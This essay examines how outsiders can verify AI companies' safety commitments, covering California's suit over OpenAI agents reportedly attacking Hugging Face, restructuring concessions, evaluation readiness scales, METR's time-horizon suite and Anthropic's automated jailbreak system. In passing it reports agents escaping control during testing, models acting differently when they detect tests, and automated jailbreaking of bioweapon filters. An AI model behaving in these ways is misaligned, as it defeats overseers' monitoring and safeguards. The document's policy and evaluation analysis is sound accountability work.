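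OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar incidents. Four days before Bonta sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Rivals' failures are relevant to whether the state is treating OpenAI fairly, but they don't make OpenAI's own assurances more accurate. The improvements OpenAI lists came after the attack, so they are mainly relevant to what a court should order it to do now.

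Bonta also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's public statement refers to them as "80 known incidents", which readers could take to mean 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The disclosure shows how much a subpoena can add to the public record. But Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise sent mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Even an attorney general may have to go to court for information that an evaluator embedded in the company could look up.

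The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every user who had relied on a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. An order specifying how OpenAI must monitor its tests would give outsiders a much firmer standard for judging its conduct than the company's own descriptions. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

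Federal officials are investigating too. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI.

### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

California already had a separate set of promises from OpenAI. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. In return for the approval, OpenAI made 20 concessions, most of them about how the nonprofit would oversee the company.

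Not For Private Gain reviewed all 20 in September 2026. It rated five "compliant", eight "presumed compliant", one "partially compliant", three "potentially noncompliant" and one "uncertain". It left two "to be determined" because they were not yet due. The table gives some examples.

| Concession | Rating in September 2026 | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish OpenAI's Charter | Compliant | The Charter on the company's website |
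| Let the nonprofit's safety committee halt model releases | Compliant | Court testimony that it formally requested two delays |
| Have directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | That the rule exists, but not how directors apply it |
| Give the nonprofit staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | Announced hires, but not the agreement |
| Have a majority of independent directors | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' business ties, but not how the board judges independence |
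| Meet the attorneys general regularly | Presumed compliant | Nothing |
| Train directors who serve on both boards | Presumed compliant | Nothing |
| Appoint a second director who serves only the nonprofit | To be determined | The membership of both boards |
| Publish a report on the mission every year | To be determined | The report, once it is out |

The easiest concessions to check are those that leave a public document or a name on a list. The reviewers rated concessions "presumed compliant" when they had seen no sign of a breach, but in some cases a breach would not have been visible. On the scale proposed earlier, most of these eight concessions would be "not publicly verifiable". The public knows about the safety committee's two delays only because its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The published excerpts of his testimony don't include which models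 the committee delayed or why.

Two of the three "potentially noncompliant" ratings go beyond the literal wording of what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI agreed to put a rule in the company's charter that directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety, and the charter contains that rule. The reviewers doubt that directors follow it, citing the Hugging Face attack. They accept that most directors are independent under a narrow definition, but object that a majority have business ties to OpenAI or its industry. Both concerns are reasonable, but a tracker should record them separately from whether OpenAI did what it agreed to do.

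The third such rating concerns the nonprofit's resources. The reviewers found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had announced hires for grantmaking. This is worrying because the safety committee's members are part-time directors, but OpenAI could have lent the committee staff without announcing it.

OpenAI has since completed one of the open items. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the concession, but OpenAI did what it agreed to do.

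The report card, written a year after the deal, claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. But by its own account this happened over roughly two years, and the first team, Superalignment, closed in May 2024, well before the deal. The report card also faults OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement, whereas Not For Private Gain rates the mission concession "compliant" because it found no change after the restructuring. The change the report card describes took place during the restructuring, so the two assessments partly address different questions.

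Both groups are critics of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", and one of its authors, Tyler Whitmer, is a lawyer for the nonprofits that sued OpenAI and four other companies in November. The report card mentions a letter its authors sent Bonta in May. That month EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, delivered a letter asking him to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), so the coalition probably wrote the card. Their views don't make their facts wrong, and the September review credits OpenAI where it found evidence, but the two reviews don't amount to an independent audit.

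OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. The reviewers want OpenAI to state in the report when the safety committee used its powers, how the committee learned of incidents before the Hugging Face attack, and how much money and staff the committee has. They ask for specific numbers that readers can compare from year to year. The California agreement requires OpenAI to show progress towards the mission in the report, which it could try to do mainly by describing its charitable grants. The agreement also lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, so the state could pursue questions the report leaves open.

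### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal penalties. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set dates for some of the work. The dates and quoted wording below come from a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Item | Date | Wording | Evidence promised |
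|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Firm: "agreed" | None mentioned |
| Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas | 31 December 2026 | Firm: "agreed" | The announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Firm: "committed" | None mentioned |
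| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Aim: "will aim" | None mentioned |

Even the item with promised evidence requires little, because a company can complete it by announcing a process before any of the controls are operational. Those controls are supposed to stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

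The order of the dates also limits what the first checks can find. Companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so the auditors may start with no agreed standards to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due. A committee that meets on time could confirm that its company has hired people and written standards, but it would have little or no evidence of how the standards work in practice. A second review later in 2027 would be more informative, but the December statement, as CNA reports it, sets no date for one.

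Companies could make the January deadlines much easier to track by publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the audit, the standards and the date of the committee's meeting. None of this would reveal how to attack a model. If companies don't publish these details, outsiders will have to rely on statements from the companies or the White House, both of which want the accord to look successful. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might be sued for deception, even though the accord is unenforceable.

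### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union has stronger enforcement powers than California. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, order changes, and evaluate the models itself, so it doesn't have to accept a company's description of them. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, 3 per cent is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

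New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to SB 53, but it gives large developers 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Audits could fill the largest gap in SB 53, under which the company writes the framework, follows it in private and reports on its own compliance.

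### Do binding promises become thinner?

A company that can be fined for breaking its safety commitments has a reason to commit to less. In May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI designed it specifically to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it is weaker than the Preparedness Framework, which remains in effect.

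The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop development when a model reaches "critical" capability in certain fields, but the newer framework omits this. The older framework also commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on evaluations and on tests of its safeguards, while under the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally, whereas the newer one mostly concerns models it releases. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

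SB 53 does little to prevent this because it requires companies to address certain topics without setting a minimum standard for most of them. A company must describe its approach to outside assessment, but saying that it "may" seek such assessment arguably meets that requirement. The reduced coverage of internal models is harder to defend, since the law explicitly requires a company's framework to address the risks of internal use.

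The timing doesn't prove that the law caused the change. OpenAI also had to satisfy the EU, and other companies weakened their pause pledges for competitive reasons. Fines alone seem too small to explain it. A company that promises ten named tests before every release and makes 12 releases a year has to run 120 tests. If it misses one in a hundred and pays the maximum penalty each time, it will pay an average of $1.2 million a year. A large AI company could easily afford that, but its lawyers might still advise against making ten precise promises when one vague promise would satisfy the law.

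OpenAI said in its voluntary Preparedness Framework that it would update the document before any model reached a critical level, because it had not yet specified safeguards for such models. In August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. But according to Not For Private Gain, it designated Astra as critical in cybersecurity on 1 September without having made the update. The older document's stronger wording therefore didn't ensure that OpenAI wrote down the safeguards in time.

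A thinner framework may also protect a company less than its lawyers expect. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. Bonta's suit relies on a broader law that also covers blog posts and other public assurances. If OpenAI keeps telling the public that it follows the Preparedness Framework, a serious departure from that framework could be deceptive even if the newer framework allows the departure. However, companies could respond by publishing fewer assurances of any kind, which would leave outsiders less to check.

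California's law adds the most enforceability where companies can't choose the wording of their obligations. It requires a report by the day of release, whatever a company's framework says, and a missing report is easy to spot. The law adds much less where it enforces whatever a company has decided to promise. Legislators could reduce the incentive to weaken frameworks by requiring specific tests, safeguards for internal models and outside audits from every large developer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI itself wrote to Newsom after the Hugging Face attack in favour of adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. A company may reasonably prefer a strict law to a strict voluntary promise because the law also binds its competitors.

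## Readiness stages for safety research and evaluation methods

A law that requires a safety test is only useful if the test works. A company could run the same test before every release, as promised, and still learn nothing because its newest model answers every question correctly. Anyone tracking commitments therefore needs a way to record how well a method has been shown to work, separately from whether a company uses it. NASA has had one for spacecraft parts since the 1970s. Other engineers have adapted it to machine learning, but it is poorly suited to methods for testing AI safety.

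### NASA's nine levels

NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from a scientific principle to a system that has worked on a real mission. The table simplifies the definitions in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* and GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020).

| Level | What engineers have shown | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles | Peer-reviewed research |
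| 2 | A possible use, still speculative | A written case for its feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | The critical function works in principle | Laboratory or simulation results that match predictions |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Tests of a rough version |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Tests under simulated operating conditions |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | Tests of a version close to the final design |
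| 7 | A prototype works in the real operating environment | Results from that environment |
| 8 | The finished system works | Tests across the full range of expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system has worked on a mission | Operational records |

A "relevant environment" reproduces the conditions most likely to make the technology fail, such as the vibration of a launch. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its engineering handbook, describes a readiness level as a technology's performance history. Engineers assign a level based on what somebody has already demonstrated and under what conditions, whereas the red, amber and green ratings are forecasts.

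GAO recommends that an independent team assign the levels. The team first identifies the critical technologies, meaning those the system needs that are new or used in a new way. It agrees with the project's manager on what evidence each level requires. It then reads the test reports, interviews the people who ran the tests, and checks that they tested a realistic version of each technology in realistic conditions, often enough for the results to be statistically significant. If the team and the manager can't agree on a level, the report gives both views and the evidence for each.

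The team can also decline to give a rating when the tests are too unrealistic or inconclusive. Trackers of AI commitments should allow this too, because a reviewer who has to choose a number will usually choose one even when the evidence is inadequate.

A system's level is no higher than that of its least mature part. If four components are at level 9 and a fifth is at level 4, the system is at level 4, or lower if nobody has made the parts work together. GAO generally wants a technology to reach level 7 before engineers build it into a larger system, but accepts level 6 for spacecraft because testing in space is often impractical. AI developers have a similar problem with the worst dangers, since nobody can test a safeguard against bioweapons by letting someone try to build a bioweapon.

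### An adaptation for machine learning

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, so they can fail when the data change, even if nobody has touched the code. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) redesigns NASA's technology readiness scale to deal with this. The new scale starts at level 0, a mathematical idea. By level 2, researchers have tested the idea on simulated or public data, and by level 4 on real data. At level 5, researchers hand the work over to product developers. Lavin and colleagues want this level to be hard to pass because the organisation is about to spend a lot of money. Levels 6 to 8 cover writing reliable code, connecting it to existing systems and final testing. Level 9 is deployment, with continuous monitoring.

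Each level ends in a "gated review", at which reviewers either let the technology move up or list what it still needs. The head of the laboratory is the only reviewer at level 0, but by level 8 the panel includes representatives of everyone with a stake in the product. A "TRL Card" records the current level, the data, the assumptions and the known weaknesses. The paper's example is a card for software that helps pathologists examine brain tissue. The software is over 97 per cent accurate on the five main types of brain cancer but is only at level 4, and according to the card, a change of imaging equipment would mean retraining the whole model.

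The most useful addition is the "switchback", a planned return to an earlier level. A switchback can happen because a team discovers a technical gap, because reviewers send a component back, or because the rules require it. For example, a deployed component must return to level 7 or lower after any change and pass the reviews again. Lavin and colleagues regard switchbacks as a normal part of development and think that trying to eliminate them could stifle innovation.

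One of their examples is a NASA-backed network of cameras that watches for meteors. Its team had a promising method for training the detector on unlabelled images, but sent the method back to level 7 for more work so that it wouldn't delay the rest of the project.

The evidence that the scale improves projects is fairly weak. It consists mostly of case studies by people who worked on the projects. They sometimes claim that a team would have missed a problem without the scale, but they don't compare their projects with similar ones that didn't use it. The full TRL Card is also an internal document, so outsiders would usually lack the records they need to assign a level to an AI company's safety test.

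### Why safety methods don't fit

The operating environment of a safety test is the model being tested, which changes with every release. Under NASA's rule, proven equipment that engineers reuse in a different design and environment drops to TRL 5, at least at first. Further analysis may raise it to 6 or 7 if the new conditions are close enough to the old ones, but it is "no longer at TRL 9". The National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* gives the example of a new engine for an existing reusable rocket, which would not start at TRL 9. Under the same rule, a safety test would drop back whenever a company released a substantially different model, which may be every few months. The test could keep its level if the new model were similar enough to the last. But AI researchers have no agreed measure of how similar two models are in the ways that matter to a safety test,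 whereas engineers can measure the heat and vibration that a part must withstand.

Researchers also often don't know the right answer. Visitors to the meteor project's website could look at the previous night's detections and check whether they were really meteors. Someone testing whether a model secretly works against its developers can't check the results this way. A partial solution is to build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw, and see whether the test finds it. If the test misses the flaw, it is clearly inadequate. Finding it is some evidence that the test works, but flaws that arise by accident may look quite different.

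Unlike a rocket engine, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. GAO's advice to repeat tests until the results are significant doesn't solve this problem, because repetition reduces random error but not a consistent bias. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks but never in tasks that look like tests. After a thousand recognisable tests with no misbehaviour, researchers using the standard calculation would conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent (3 ÷ 1,000). Ten thousand tests would lower that limit to 0.03 per cent and make researchers more confident in a wrong answer.

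Negative results are another problem. If researchers spend six months finding out that a promising method doesn't work, they have made progress, since nobody else needs to try it. Lavin and colleagues allow for this at level 1, where experiments can pass review "good results or not". But at level 2, the technology has to perform as researchers earlier claimed it would. A method that fails there doesn't advance, so on a chart of levels its team looks the same as one that has done nothing.

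Finally, a safety method can lose readiness without anyone changing it. Test questions can leak into training data, attackers can learn to avoid a filter, or models can become too capable for a test. Lavin and colleagues require regular reviews after deployment, which could catch some of these problems. NASA's scale has no label for a technology that has stopped working.

### How METR's time-horizon suite wore out

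METR's best-known measurement shows how quickly a method can lose readiness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task typically takes a human expert. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simple form the curve is:

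p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half.

To estimate a model's horizon, h, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. In 2025 it had both. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the suite included 14 tasks of eight hours or longer. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 of eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

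This wasn't enough for long. In a note published the same month, METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and larger for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its author had "no idea" whether that model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval was more than twice the length of any task METR had tested.

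The choice of curve also matters more near the edge of the suite. In March, METR (2026) explained that results on very easy tasks strongly affect the curve and tend to make it too shallow. Other reasonable curves cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent, which would turn 12 hours into 7.8, and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon depends heavily on the curve's steepness, b, because it equals h × 0.25^(1 ÷ b). A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours therefore has an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours if b is 1 but only 1.2 hours if b is 0.6.

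METR eventually warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The suite had not become worse and still worked well for o3, so its readiness depended on the model being measured. A more accurate label than "ready" would have been "ready for models with horizons up to 16 hours, on software tasks". The label needs to specify software tasks because METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

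On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

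The update extends the range of the measurement, but some of the new evidence depends on human judgment. A computer can check whether a program runs, but METR's staff had to judge whether an evaluation was useful, and other experts might disagree. Under Lavin's rules, the suite would need another review after a change this large before anyone treated its new results as equivalent to the old ones.

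If a company had promised to run the January suite on every new model, by summer it might have been keeping its promise with a nearly useless test.

### "Completed" and "retired"

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic removed goals from its safety roadmap, including one on finding jailbreaks, which it labelled "completed", and one on Claude's Constitution, which it labelled "retired".

The jailbreak goal was to match Anthropic's whole bug bounty. The company built an automated system and compared it with bounties run between 20 April and 11 September against classifiers, the filters that block help with biological weapons. The comparison paired each of eight questions that the filters were supposed to block with each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

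This is a strong result. If people and the system had been equally good, the chance of the system coming out ahead on all eight questions would have been one in 256, or 0.4 per cent. The chance of it winning all 23 untied pairs would have been one in 2^23, or about one in 8.4 million, if the pairs were independent. That figure exaggerates the evidence because someone who is bad at a question will probably be bad at it against all three filters.

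The comparison is narrower than the goal, though. Anthropic had planned to focus on chemical as well as biological weapons, but reported results only for biological ones. It also compared the system with the best human submission in each pair, which doesn't measure variety. If people had found ten different weaknesses and the system had found one slightly better one, the system would still have won. Anthropic has not yet published the full comparison or explained how it scored the submissions. It had also hoped the method would help it stay ahead of large teams of government hackers, but beating bounty hunters doesn't show that it will.

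An outsider who reads "Completed" therefore learns that, by Anthropic's account, the method passed a test that was set eight months earlier, but not whether staff now use the method on every new filter or have fixed the weaknesses it found.

The retired goal was to make sure that training kept Claude in line with its Constitution, the published principles for how the model should behave. It had several parts, with very different results:

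| Part of the goal | Outcome, according to Anthropic | Label for this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done, and will continue | Operational |
| Check a sample of training data against it | Found nothing that existing reviews had missed; no longer routine | Tried and stopped |
| Assess models' behaviour, partly with interpretability | Reported for all assessed models; interpretability evidence in all recent system cards | Operational |
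| Thoroughly red-team the arguments that models are aligned | Done with model organisms, but less extensively than intended | Partly done |

The word "retired" covers all four rows, so a reader who saw only that word could reasonably guess that Anthropic had succeeded, failed or lost interest.

Stopping the data check may have been sensible, since a check that only repeats other checks wastes time. But a clean result is reassuring only if the check was able to detect problems. If a check catches a fraction d of bad examples and finds none in a random sample of n, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ (n × d), with 95 per cent confidence. For instance, if a check that catches half of all bad examples finds none in a sample of 3,000, the true rate could still be 0.2 per cent, or 20,000 bad examples in a set of ten million. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) gives neither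 a sample size nor a catch rate. The check was also meant to find only egregious problems that Claude itself could detect.

Anthropic could plant known bad examples in the data to measure what share of them the check catches. If the check caught nearly all of them, finding no others would be a useful negative result and a good reason to stop. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the data were clean or the check was weak.

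The shortfall in red-teaming is even harder to assess from outside. The goal required Anthropic to be thorough but didn't specify how many model organisms or attempts that meant, so only Anthropic knows how far it fell short of what it intended. The roadmap's alignment section no longer has a goal with a deadline, only a plan to publish changes to the Constitution within 90 days of deploying models trained on them and a promise to say more later.

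The two goals differed most in what Anthropic could compare its results with. For jailbreaks, it could set a clear test in advance because it had a group of people doing the same job. No one has a reliable way to show that a model is aligned. If companies get credit only for goals with clear tests, they will have a reason to choose research that is easy to score over research on the hardest problems.

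### Grading the evaluations themselves

An evaluation can fail in several ways, and people who propose to grade evaluations tend to concentrate on different ones.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time-horizon suite lacks validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what people think it does. METR has acknowledged that computers score all the original tasks automatically, that no task involves working with other AI agents, and that few of them punish mistakes or require the careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that the suite provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because a coding test can provide evidence about coding jobs. But in METR's November results, models did worse on tasks that need judgement, which supports his point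 that success on tidy tasks doesn't automatically carry over.

Checklists can catch some of these problems before anyone relies on a test. Lavin and colleagues recommend a rubric from Google that covers a system's data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. They compare their own framework to a pilot's checklist rather than an autopilot. GAO found that experts disagree about TRL calculators, which work out a readiness level from a standard set of questions. Supporters like that different people get the same answer, while critics worry that assessors will tick boxes instead of thinking. The same worry applies to *RAIL* (2026), which automatically classifies how ready an AI system is.

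Grades also have to be reproducible. *AgentStripes* (2026), which presents a scale for rating released versions of AI agents, found no earlier scale of this kind that reported how reliable its own levels were. In tests of the new scale, judges who saw the same evidence gave reproducible levels, but the levels were not reproducible when the evidence changed. This is a serious problem for anyone grading AI companies from outside, because the companies choose most of the evidence. Two careful graders could agree and both be wrong because a company had left out its worst result.

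Test results also may not predict what happens in real use. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only a few months, and real tasks aren't a fixed test. If staff gave better models messier work, measured progress would look slower than it was. The comparison is also a better argument against extrapolating METR's trend than against using its test suite to compare two models.

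### A candidate scale

The scale below combines these ideas with NASA's emphasis on evidence and Lavin's planned returns. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether different raters would apply it the same way. Each label should name the models, the use and the date it applies to. The last column applies the scale to METR's suite as it stood between January and November 2026.

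| Stage | Minimum evidence | METR's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A written procedure, a scoring rule, and a statement of what result would count as failure | Mostly: METR published its definition and method, but a measurement has no obvious pass mark |
| Reproduced | A second team gets similar results on the same models | In part: METR changed its testing software with little effect, but only about 15 per cent of the tasks are public |
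| Validated on known cases | The method gets the right answer where researchers already know it, with error rates | In part: the tasks have checkable answers, but Witkin disputes the human times |
| Predictive in use | Results match what later happens outside the test | Disputed, as in Naam's comparison |
| Relied on in decisions | A dated record of a decision that the result could have changed | Forecasters rely on it; company decisions are harder to confirm |
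| Expired | Evidence that the method no longer works for particular models | Yes, for horizons above 16 hours |

A tracker could shorten this to "partly validated for software tasks up to 16 hours, expired for stronger models, predictive value disputed". A negative result should get its own entry, such as "tried, added nothing to existing reviews, stopped in October 2026", so that readers don't mistake a useful failure for inactivity.

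The METR example shows one fault in the scale: methods don't go through the stages in order. Forecasters relied on the suite before anyone had settled whether it was predictive. Companies probably do the same with many safety tests, because they have to decide whether to release a model and an imperfect test is better than none. "Relied on in decisions" should not count as evidence of quality, so it would be safer to treat the stages as separate questions than as a sequence.

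Some good methods could never reach the second stage in public. If Anthropic released its automated jailbreak finder so that others could reproduce the results, attackers could use it too. An embedded evaluator could repeat the comparison in private and publish only whether the result was the same.

Tests for the worst dangers may have to stay at "validated on known cases" permanently. To show that a test for bioweapons risk is predictive, for example, researchers would need to compare its results with real attempts, and there may be few or none. A company shouldn't be marked down for a low stage that reflects the rarity of the disaster rather than careless research.

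Expiry is easy to notice when models start to solve the hardest tasks in a suite, but much harder when a model starts to recognise a test for misbehaviour, because the results may look reassuring. A tracker could require a method's developers to repeat the known-case checks on each new generation of models, and mark the method as expired if they don't. That would catch neglected methods, but would miss a model that also behaves well in those checks.
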